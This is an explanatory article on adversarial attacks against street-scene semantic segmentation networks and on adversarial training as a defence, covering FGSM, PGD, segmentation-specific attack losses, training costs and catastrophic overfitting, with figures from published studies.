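# Adversarial training for semantic segmentation of driving scenes: single-step and multi-step defences, their costs and their limits

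## What is an adversarial attack on a street-scene segmentation network, and how does training defend against it?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Automated vehicles use neural networks to do this so that they can find the road surface and whatever stands on it. An attacker who knows the network can make it mislabel most of a street image by shifting the colours by amounts that a person would hardly notice. Such a deliberately harmful change is called an adversarial attack. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates attacks while the network is still learning and trains it to label the altered images correctly. The extra computing time this takes depends mainly on how much computation goes into each attack.

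### What the network outputs

The network takes a colour image of height H and width W as H × W × 3 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of every pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. It outputs H × W × C numbers, where C is the number of classes, giving each pixel a probability for road, a probability for car, and so on. The final label map, called the mask, assigns each pixel its most probable class.

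In a vehicle, the mask is an intermediate product. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists local planning and collision avoidance among the uses of drivable-space perception. It also notes that pixel masks depend on the camera's viewpoint, contain little information about how lanes connect, and need further processing before a planner can use them. Much of the industry is moving to end-to-end models that skip these intermediate steps, though *Annotation-Free Detection of Drivable Areas and Curbs Leveraging LiDAR Point Cloud Maps* (2026) argues that drivable-area detection remains crucial for interpretability and safety assurance. Mask scores therefore measure damage to one component rather than how often a vehicle would crash.

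The standard street-scene dataset is Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, and finely labelled 5,000 images, spending more than an hour and a half on each. There are 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, all 1024 × 2048 pixels, and no city appears in more than one set. The benchmark scores 19 of the 30 labelled classes and ignores pixels marked "void". When two people labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 98% of the pixels that neither had marked void. The team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, and Cityscapes' *dataset overview* specifies daytime and good or medium weather. Cityscapes withholds the test labels, and robustness studies usually report results on the 500 validation images.

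The non-driving datasets usually used for comparison are PASCAL VOC, which contains photographs of everyday subjects with 20 object classes plus background, and ADE20K, which contains a wide range of indoor and outdoor scenes. Results on them may not carry over to street scenes. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that background makes up 74% of the pixels in PASCAL VOC's validation images. A network can therefore have high pixel accuracy there without finding many objects.

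### Scoring a mask

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. It is easy to interpret, but it can stay high even when the network makes errors that matter in traffic. For example, an image of 10,000 pixels might contain 7,000 of road, 2,900 of car and 100 of one distant pedestrian. A network that labels the pedestrian as road and everything else correctly still has a pixel accuracy of 99%.

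Intersection over union (IoU) treats each class separately:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels of the class that the network labels correctly, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of pixels of the class that it misses. In the example, car has an IoU of 100%, road has 7,000/7,100 or 98.6%, and pedestrian has 0%. The average over the classes, called mean IoU or mIoU, is 66.2%. Missing the one pedestrian lowers accuracy by one point and mIoU by 34 points.

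That example overstates how much mIoU falls when a network misses a pedestrian, because benchmarks add up TP, FP and FN over the whole test set before dividing. If the same image appears alongside 99 copies in which the network does find the pedestrian, pedestrian IoU is 99% and mIoU is 99.7%. To counter this bias towards large objects, Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score that gives small instances more weight. Halmosi and colleagues instead compute IoU for each image and then average. Most robustness papers report only pixel accuracy and the pooled, class-averaged mIoU, so a network can score well on both while missing many pedestrians.

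### What the attacker may do

An attack adds a perturbation δ to the image x. With no limit on δ the attacker could simply substitute another photograph, so studies impose one:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The left-hand side, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single colour value. The limit ε is the perturbation radius, usually set to 8/255, or about 0.03, which is eight of the 255 steps in 8-bit colour. The attacker may change every colour value in the image, and a full Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million of them.

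The number of inputs largely explains why such small changes have such large effects. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a single weighted sum over n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε·m·n. For a fixed radius ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them.

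Perturbations at the usual radius of 8/255 may not be invisible, though the literature tends to suggest they are. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) put the threshold of visibility at about 0.015, half that radius, but a year later Halmosi and colleagues described perturbations at 8/255 as invisible.

Most of the evidence assumes a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. Real attackers would rarely have this much access, since manufacturers do not usually release their weights and few people can edit individual values in a car's camera feed. The assumption is still useful for testing because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one. Secrecy is also weak protection, since networks with different designs and training data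 often misclassify the same attacked image, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed.

An undefended network has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Halmosi and Jelasity show a Cityscapes image on which a perturbation of only 0.0011 made a network mislabel 99.18% of pixels. The perturbation is less than a third of one 8-bit colour step, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would round most of it away. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepLabv3, a widely used segmentation network, scored 60.09% mIoU across the unaltered Cityscapes dataset (clean mIoU) and 1.54% under a 20-step attack at 8/255 (robust mIoU). A robust mIoU is hard to interpret without knowing the attack, because a stronger attack gives a lower score.

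### One gradient step or several

Ordinary training measures the network's error with a loss L, computes how L changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce L. An attacker does nearly the same computation for the image's pixels, then changes them to increase L. In segmentation, L is normally the cross-entropy (a penalty for giving the true class a low probability), averaged over all pixels.

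The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the true labels, and ∇ₓ L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

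The operation Π clips every value back to within ε of the original. Both methods also keep values between 0 and 1.

Suppose a road pixel has a red value of 0.500, the gradient there is +0.0002, and ε = 0.03. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it raises the value to 0.530, as it would if the gradient were +5. *Single-step Adversarial Training for Semantic Segmentation* (Wiens and Hammer, 2022) trains its multi-step network using three-step PGD with α = 0.01. With this setting, the first step raises the value to 0.510. The second gradient is computed on an image in which all the other values have also moved. If it is still positive, the value rises to 0.520. If the third gradient is negative, the final value is 0.510, a correction FGSM cannot make because it computes only one gradient.

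Clipping matters when the steps could add up to more than the allowed change. Wiens and Hammer tested their networks with a ten-step attack at α = 0.004. If every step is positive, the value reaches 0.528 after seven steps. The eighth would raise it to 0.532, but clipping keeps it at 0.530.

FGSM is exact when the model is linear, as in logistic regression. A deep network's loss is curved, so a direction that raises it at the original image may lower it at a distance of 0.03. This is why PGD is the stronger attack, and why researchers often add the number of steps to its name, as in PGD-20. Researchers also use the name PGD differently. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reserve it for attacks that start from a random point within the radius, and call the version without a random start the basic iterative method, or BIM. Halmosi and Jelasity start from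 the clean image and call it PGD. Attacks designed for segmentation use the same method and mostly change how the pixels count in the loss.

### Training on attacked images

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the first cheap recipe for the defence. They trained on a loss that was half clean and half FGSM-attacked, and on handwritten digits the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The formulation that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the defence as a min-max problem. For segmentation it reads:

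min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/HW) Σⱼ ℓ(f_θ,ⱼ(x + δ), yⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the H × W pixels, f_θ,ⱼ is the prediction at pixel j, yⱼ its true label, ℓ the loss at that pixel, and E the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attack, which chooses one perturbation per image to maximise the average loss over all its pixels. The outer minimum is the training. In practice, each update attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the network has changed.

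Under this formula, if training finds the true inner maximum and makes it small, no perturbation within the radius can do much harm. But an attack finds only some damaging perturbation, seldom the worst one, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the maximum. Training can reduce that bound while the true maximum stays high, so the strength of the defence depends on how close the attack gets to the maximum.

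Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD is good enough to train on. They started it from 100,000 random points for each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. However, their images were small and had a single label each, while a street scene has two million labels. FGSM is plainly worse, because training on it can make a network suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

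### What the extra steps cost

Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more of each, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times the computation of normal training. Shafahi and colleagues state this rule, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeats it, adding that the harder problem may also need more passes through the data. The finished network runs as fast as an undefended one because the extra computation happens only during training.

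Training takes less computation if only some of the images are attacked. Many segmentation studies attack half the images and leave the rest clean to protect accuracy on ordinary images. The clean images need only the normal amount of computation, so the average per image is 1 + k/2 times that of normal training.

| Attack steps | Cost at 100% adversarial share | Cost at 50% adversarial share |
|---|---|---|
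| 1 | 2 × normal | 1.5 × normal |
| 3 | 4 × normal | 2.5 × normal |
| 7 | 8 × normal | 4.5 × normal |

A loss that is half clean can still require an attack on every image. Song and colleagues' objective, for example, adds a clean term and an attacked term for each image, so it saves no computation on attacks.

Measured training times are shorter than the rule implies, partly because an attack step takes less computation than a weight update. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for normal training and 5,418 for seven-step training, a factor of 6.9 rather than 8. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a backward pass that computes only the image's gradient takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass, while a normal backward pass takes about as much as two. On that count, seven-step training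 with an ordinary loss would take about 5.7 times as much arithmetic as normal training, so the measured factor of 6.9 falls between the two estimates.

The gap between predicted and measured training time is much wider on Cityscapes. At a 50% share, Wiens and Hammer measured 12.5% extra training time for FGSM and 45.9% for three-step training, where the rule predicts 50% and 150%. Loading, resizing, rotating and blurring large images probably takes up much of the training time, and no attack lengthens that part. The three-step increase is 3.7 times the FGSM increase, not far from the factor of 3 that the rule implies. The rule is therefore a fair guide to how much time one attack adds relative to another, but a poor guide to total training time on a particular machine.

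By the rule, a developer who attacks every image needs four times as much computation for seven-step training as for single-step training. The choice between them depends on how much robustness single-step training gives up and whether seven-step training provides the robustness expected of it.

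## Why is it harder to fool every pixel than to fool a classifier?

An attack on a segmentation network has to change the decision at every pixel with a single perturbation, while an attack on an image classifier has to change only one decision. One gradient step often leaves a third or more of an undefended network's clean mIoU intact, while ten steps can leave almost none. Part of the difficulty comes from the cross-entropy loss, which attackers adopted from image classification. Several newer attacks weight pixels differently in that loss.

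### Pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient

For a classifier, a higher loss means the network is closer to a wrong answer, and the attack is finished once the answer is wrong. In segmentation, the loss is an average over pixels, so it can keep rising without any more pixels becoming wrong. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (*SegPGD*, 2022) therefore tracked the share of misclassified pixels separately from the loss. When they attacked an adversarially trained network on PASCAL VOC with ordinary PGD, most of the loss came from pixels that were already wrong.

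Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, traced the problem to the gradient. The attack follows a sum with a contribution from each of 100,000 or more pixels:

∇ₓ L = Σₐ Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂uₐₖ) · ∇ₓ uₐₖ

Here uₐₖ is the network's raw score for class k at pixel a, before conversion to probabilities. The factor ∇ₓ uₐₖ describes how that score responds to changes in the image, and ∂ℓ/∂uₐₖ is the weight the loss gives that score. Under cross-entropy, the weight on the true class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class.

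A pixel that the attack has already caused the network to mislabel, with p = 0.01, has a weight of 0.99, while a pixel that the network still labels correctly, with p = 0.9, has a weight of 0.1. The mislabelled pixel counts almost ten times as much, although lowering its p further does not make the attack more successful.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the loss gradient summed over all pixels, so a few pixels that are already misclassified can reverse the direction of a change. Suppose one colour value affects ten pixels equally strongly. Raising it would increase the loss on nine correctly classified pixels, which together contribute 9 × 0.1 = +0.9 to the sum, but reduce the loss on one misclassified pixel, which contributes −0.99. The sum is −0.09, so the attack lowers the value. This makes the misclassified pixel slightly more wrong and moves the nine correct pixels further from error.

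The imbalance exists even before the first step, because no network labels every pixel correctly. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a pixel accuracy of 95.3% on Cityscapes for an undefended PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network. If its correct pixels had p = 0.99 and its wrong ones p = 0.2, the wrong 4.7% would hold about 80% of the total weight. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot correct this imbalance later.

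### SegPGD and its one-step form

Gu and colleagues' remedy, SegPGD, splits the loss into two parts and weights them differently:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss of correct pixels) + λ · (loss of wrong pixels)

The weight on misclassified pixels rises during the attack according to λ(t) = (t − 1)/2T, where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a ten-step attack, λ rises by 0.05 per step, from 0 at the first step to 0.45 at the tenth, while the weight on correctly classified pixels falls from 1 to 0.55. The attack rechecks which pixels are correct before each step.

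Multiplying these values by the cross-entropy weights shows how long the rebalancing lasts. At the first step, the misclassified pixel from the example has a combined weight of 0 and the correctly classified one has 0.1. By the third step, the misclassified pixel again has slightly more weight, at 0.099 against 0.090. At the tenth, the weights are 0.446 and 0.055, a ratio of about eight to one, which is close to that of plain PGD. For pixels that are this badly wrong, SegPGD therefore differs from PGD mainly in its first few steps.

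The weight on wrong pixels, λ, has to rise again because pixels that were already fooled can become correct as the perturbation changes to fool new ones. Gu and colleagues tried holding λ constant at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the rising schedule lowered mIoU further. Two curved schedules worked about as well as the linear one, so the exact shape seems to matter little.

With one step, the formula gives λ = 0, so the attack counts only the pixels that the network labels correctly. Gu and colleagues call this version SegFGSM. Their text gives λ = 1 at one point, which would mean attacking only the pixels the network already mislabels, but this contradicts the formula and their description elsewhere.

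### How much do the extra steps add?

SegFGSM lets us estimate how much of FGSM's weakness comes from the imbalance. Gu and colleagues attacked two undefended networks on Cityscapes at a radius of 0.03, with a step size of 0.03 for FGSM and 0.01 for PGD.

| Attack | Gradient steps | PSPNet, mIoU (%) | DeepLabv3, mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.98 | 73.82 |
| FGSM | 1 | 43.76 | 42.79 |
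| SegFGSM | 1 | 38.53 | 37.97 |
| PGD | 10 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| PGD | 100 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

On PSPNet, counting only the correct pixels lowers mIoU by a further 5.2 points. Ten steps of plain PGD lower it by 42.8 points compared with FGSM, even with the imbalance left in place. One-step attacks on an undefended network at this radius are therefore weak mostly because they cannot recompute the gradient as the image changes, and less because of the imbalance. The imbalance matters more when the radius is very small or the network has been adversarially trained, because a ten-step attack then leaves more pixels to fool.

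In an independent test, *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap. A DeepLabv3 network attacked on Cityscapes at 8/255 scored 28.3% mIoU under FGSM and 1.1% under ten-step PGD. They say they used the test images, but Cityscapes withholds the labels for those, so it is unclear which images they scored.

He and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the images. Their figures correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 8/255 for FGSM and 2.6/255 for PGD. PGD did much more damage with about a third of the change, so the direction of the perturbation mattered more than its size.

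Their results are less favourable to SegPGD. It left 2.1% mIoU on the same network, slightly more than plain PGD, and PGD was the stronger attack on all six combinations of network and dataset they tried. They used their own implementation and only ten steps, while Gu and colleagues used up to 100. The advantage of SegPGD over PGD evidently depends on the set-up.

### Smoother weights, masks and a bounded loss

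SegPGD's weight jumps whenever a pixel changes from correct to wrong. At the first step of an attack, a pixel that is barely correct has full weight and one that is barely wrong has none. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *CosPGD*, replaced the jump with a smooth score for how well the prediction matches the true label. As Croce and colleagues write it for segmentation, each pixel's cross-entropy is multiplied by

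w = σ(u_y) / ‖σ(u)‖₂

where u_y is the score of the true class and the function σ squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1. With three classes, squeezed scores of 0.9 for the true class and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others give a weight of 0.97. If the true class has 0.05 and the others have 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is 0.06. The attack needs no schedule, and it also works on tasks without classes, such as estimating motion between video frames.

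On PASCAL VOC, Agnihotri and colleagues found that CosPGD's gradients changed direction less often from one step to the next than those of PGD or SegPGD. With steadier gradients, fewer of the attack's steps should undo earlier progress.

Croce and colleagues proposed two other ways of reducing the weight of lost pixels. Masked cross-entropy gives every wrong pixel a weight of zero at every step, which is the λ = 0 setting that Gu and colleagues had found wanting. The alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, and its gradient fades to zero as p approaches 0. By their derivation, its weight on the true class's score is

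½ · p · (1 − p) · ln((1 + p)/p)

This gives a weight of 0.023 for the lost pixel in the example and 0.034 for the correct one. The weight peaks at about 0.15 when p is near 0.3. A pixel with that confidence is often close to changing its label, so the attack concentrates on pixels that can still be misclassified or that could easily return to their correct label.

Masking ignores pixels that are already misclassified, which risks letting them return to the correct label. It was still the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of Croce and colleagues' 18 tests, with larger margins at larger perturbation radii. They conjecture that a large radius lets the attack push misclassified pixels so far from the correct label that they seldom return, so ignoring them is safe. At a small radius, many misclassified pixels are only just wrong, and a loss that still gives them some weight works better.

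### The ensemble attack SEA

Different losses worked best in different tests, so Croce and colleagues combined three of them in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). SEA attacks each image separately with the Jensen–Shannon loss, masked cross-entropy and class-balanced masked cross-entropy, running 300 steps for each, and keeps the most damaging result.

The balanced version targets mIoU rather than pixel accuracy. An attacker cannot easily optimise pooled mIoU one image at a time. But the IoU of a class can never exceed the share of that class's pixels that the network labels correctly:

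TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

Lowering that share for every class therefore lowers an upper bound on mIoU. The attack does this by dividing each pixel's loss by the number of training-set pixels in its class, so a pedestrian pixel counts for much more than a road pixel.

The effect appears in Croce and colleagues' attacks on an undefended network on PASCAL VOC at a radius of 0.5/255. Plain masking reduced pixel accuracy to 33.2% and mIoU to 13.0%. The balanced loss left accuracy higher, at 37.9%, but mIoU lower, at 10.1%. SEA as a whole reduced them to 31.1% and 8.6%.

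SEA also searches for perturbations differently, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and starting with a radius larger than the permitted one. Croce and colleagues had noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck at the permitted radius although larger perturbations could fool the network completely. For a final radius of 8/255, SEA takes 90 steps at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255, clipping the perturbation to the new radius at each reduction. With the same total number of steps, this search beat both a single long run at the final radius and three shorter runs from random starting points in almost every comparison.

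For pixel accuracy, SEA can simply take the lowest score for each image. For mIoU, the most damaging choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others. SEA therefore starts with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set, then goes through the images in random order and switches to another attack's result wherever that lowers the overall mIoU. The selection usually stops changing after five to ten rounds. The resulting combination is strong but not necessarily the worst possible, so even SEA's mIoU may be somewhat too high.

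The full SEA procedure takes 900 gradient steps per image, which limits it to testing finished networks. Raising the number of steps per loss from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points. All three of its attacks rely on gradients, so it can overestimate the robustness of a network whose gradients are misleading (gradient obfuscation). Croce and colleagues tested SEA on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K but not on a driving dataset.

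### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues published a more flexible loss in May 2026. It has one adjustable parameter, q:

ℓ_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At lower values of q, it multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q), which is tiny for a confidently misclassified pixel and close to 1 for a confidently correct one. By their analysis, the gradient is strongest around p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0 and 0 for q = 1.

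No single value of q was best for all networks, datasets and radii, so TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. It focuses first on pixels that the network labels correctly and confidently, then on less certain ones, and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. SegPGD follows the same order, but TsallisPGD's weights change continuously with confidence. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates on separate validation images and used it unchanged in all their tests.

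The table applies the losses to the two example pixels. Only the ratio within each row matters, because the attacks use only the sign of the summed gradient.

| Loss | Weight of the lost pixel (p = 0.01) | Weight of the correct pixel (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, step 1 of 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, step 10 of 10 | 0.446 | 0.055 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 |
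| Jensen–Shannon | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 (start) | 0.000001 | 0.073 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| Tsallis, q = 1 (end) | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Matyasko and colleagues compared six attacks on seven networks, five of them adversarially trained, at three radii each, which gave 21 settings. Every attack used APGD with 300 steps and the shrinking radius, so the attacks differed only in their loss. Rank 1 is the strongest attack. The last column gives the mIoU of the undefended Cityscapes PSPNet under each attack at a radius of a quarter of one 8-bit colour step. Its mIoU on clean images was 68.6%.

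| Attack | Average rank, pixel accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | PSPNet mIoU at 0.25/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 12.9 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 9.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 6.5 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 5.8 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 5.0 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 5.6 |

TsallisPGD was best or joint best in 16 of the 21 settings on accuracy and in 13 on mIoU. Its lead is less clear on street scenes. In the six Cityscapes settings, masked cross-entropy was best or joint best on accuracy five times and TsallisPGD three times. On the undefended PSPNet, the choice of loss soon stops mattering as the radius grows. At 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius, even plain cross-entropy reduced mIoU to 1.0%.

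The ranking also depends on how the attacks search. Croce and colleagues found SegPGD stronger than CosPGD on pixel accuracy in all 18 of their tests, but they ran both with ordinary PGD and used APGD and the shrinking radius only for their own losses. When every attack used the same search, CosPGD was stronger than SegPGD on average, so some of the advantage Croce and colleagues reported for their own losses probably came from the better search.

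### When one step seemed to beat many

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found the single-step attack FGSM unexpectedly effective on Cityscapes. At large radii it even beat multi-step attacks, which appears to contradict the idea that single-step attacks are weak. The table shows the mIoU of undefended PSPNets under their attacks. On clean images, these models scored 74.4% on Cityscapes and 75.9% on PASCAL VOC. The multi-step attack is PGD without a random start.

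| Radius | Steps in the multi-step attack | Cityscapes, FGSM (%) | Cityscapes, multi-step (%) | VOC, FGSM (%) | VOC, multi-step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5 | 36.3 | 16.4 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| 8/255 | 10 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 29.2 | 7.8 |
| 16/255 | 20 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 26.7 | 5.2 |
| 32/255 | 36 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 21.2 | 2.8 |

Differences in radius explain much of the contradiction. At 8/255, the radius Gu and colleagues also used, ten steps did more damage than one. FGSM did more damage only at 16/255 and 32/255, by two or three points, when both attacks had already destroyed most of the mask. Arnab and colleagues describe perturbations of 32/255 as conspicuous. The reversal looks larger in their main charts because the multi-step attack there is targeted, steering each pixel towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On Cityscapes, that attack left 8.8% mIoU at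 32/255.

The multi-step attack was also limited by its small steps. Each step changed a colour value by 1/255, so 36 steps could move it by at most 36/255, barely more than the radius of 32/255. A value could reach the limit only if no more than two of its steps went in the opposite direction. FGSM moves almost every value the full distance in one step. The 100-step attack by Gu and colleagues was much less constrained, since its steps of 0.01 add up to 33 times its own radius.

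But short steps cannot be the whole explanation. Arnab and colleagues used the same settings on PASCAL VOC, where the multi-step attack was far more effective than FGSM at every radius in the table. It was about equally effective on both datasets, so the unusual result is FGSM's strength on Cityscapes. They suggested that Cityscapes images vary less than those in PASCAL VOC, which might make a network more susceptible to single-step attacks, but they did not test this.

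Later measurements do not consistently support an explanation based on the dataset. Under FGSM at 8/255, Arnab and colleagues' PSPNet kept 22% of its clean mIoU on Cityscapes and 38% on PASCAL VOC. Gu and colleagues' PSPNet kept more on Cityscapes (59%) than on PASCAL VOC (48%). He and colleagues' DeepLabv3 kept less on Cityscapes (37%) than on PASCAL VOC (45%), as in Arnab and colleagues' results, but the difference was smaller.

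FGSM left 16.0% mIoU on one undefended Cityscapes PSPNet and 43.76% on another, even though the radius, step count and step size were the same. Arnab and colleagues used a feature extractor with 101 layers instead of 50, and they shrank the images to half their width and height. Either difference could have contributed to the gap of almost 28 points, as could the way each network was trained, and no experiment has separated these factors. Ten steps of PGD, by contrast, brought undefended networks below 10% in all three studies.

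## Why does training on single-step attacks collapse?

Catastrophic overfitting can happen within one pass through the training data. Accuracy on the single-step attacks rises while robustness to multi-step attacks disappears, so nothing looks wrong during training. Researchers found this failure in image classifiers and have mostly studied it there. The typical experiment trains ResNet-18, a small classification network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and reports the percentage of images classified correctly.

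### What a training log shows

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a typical collapse. After about 22 epochs (passes through the training data), the network's accuracy was 43.5% under single-step FGSM and 40.1% under multi-step PGD. Around epoch 23, accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7% and accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been almost as damaging as the multi-step one.

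Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the weights many times per epoch. The collapse took about 75 weight updates, a fifth of an epoch. Over 100 updates spanning the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The only early sign, which a developer who tests once per epoch would miss, was that the FGSM and PGD perturbations began to point in different directions 200 to 300 updates beforehand.

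A weak multi-step test can miss the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network.

The collapse also happens with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it for training on a one-step version of DeepFool, another gradient attack. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, also produced it with multi-step training at a radius of 16/255. When each step was 12/255 or longer, adding steps did not prevent it. Long steps therefore seem to cause the collapse, and single-step training normally takes the longest step the radius allows.

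### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues found that starting each attack from a random point within the radius often prevented the collapse. They tested their networks with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14 | 38.86 |
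| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | not given | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Early stopping means running PGD on a few training images at intervals and ending training when accuracy on them drops. It preserved some robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, because the network had not finished learning.

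Wong and colleagues concluded that random-start training was as effective as PGD training. That is true when compared with earlier published PGD results of around 46%, but their own seven-step network was 4.6 points more robust than their best single-step one. The seven-step network took 69 minutes to train and the single-step one took 12.

A lack of variety in the training attacks does not explain the collapse. Plain FGSM changes almost every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes, and random starts were suggested to work by adding this variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by training on PGD attacks whose final changes they pushed out to +ε or −ε. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

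One proposed explanation is that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. After clipping, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 changes colour values by a root mean square of about 7/255. With early stopping in both cases, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well, at 45.35% against 45.60%. The smaller perturbation only delays the collapse to a larger radius. Random-start training worked up to a radius of 9/255 but left no robustness at 10/255.

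Perturbation size cannot fully explain the collapse either. N-FGSM, a later method with stronger random noise, avoids it while using larger perturbations than plain FGSM, as Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*.

Results conflict on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a radius of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw random-start training collapse while plain FGSM training survived. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reprints figures from the N-FGSM paper that show the opposite, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so chance may account for some of the difference.

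### The loss bends between the clean and the attacked image

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, and Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) showed in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* how training can break this condition. Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph of a dog both before any change and after the full FGSM step of 8/255, but misclassifies it after a step of 3/255 in the same direction. Training uses only the image at 8/255, where the loss is already low, so it doesn't correct the error at 3/255. PGD can find this error because it takes shorter steps.

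Kim and colleagues measured how many images had such a gap by testing 100 points along each attack direction. In one long training run, gaps appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell. They disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, when robustness returned, and then came back for good. The timing matches partly by definition, since an image with a gap is vulnerable to a smaller perturbation.

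Kim and colleagues' repair, which picks a step length for each image, prevented the collapse. In a second experiment, they gave every image the same step length, set in each epoch to the average under their repair, and the network collapsed. Shortening the average step was therefore not enough to prevent collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending in random directions instead, using gradient alignment:

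cos( ∇ₓ L(x), ∇ₓ L(x + η) )

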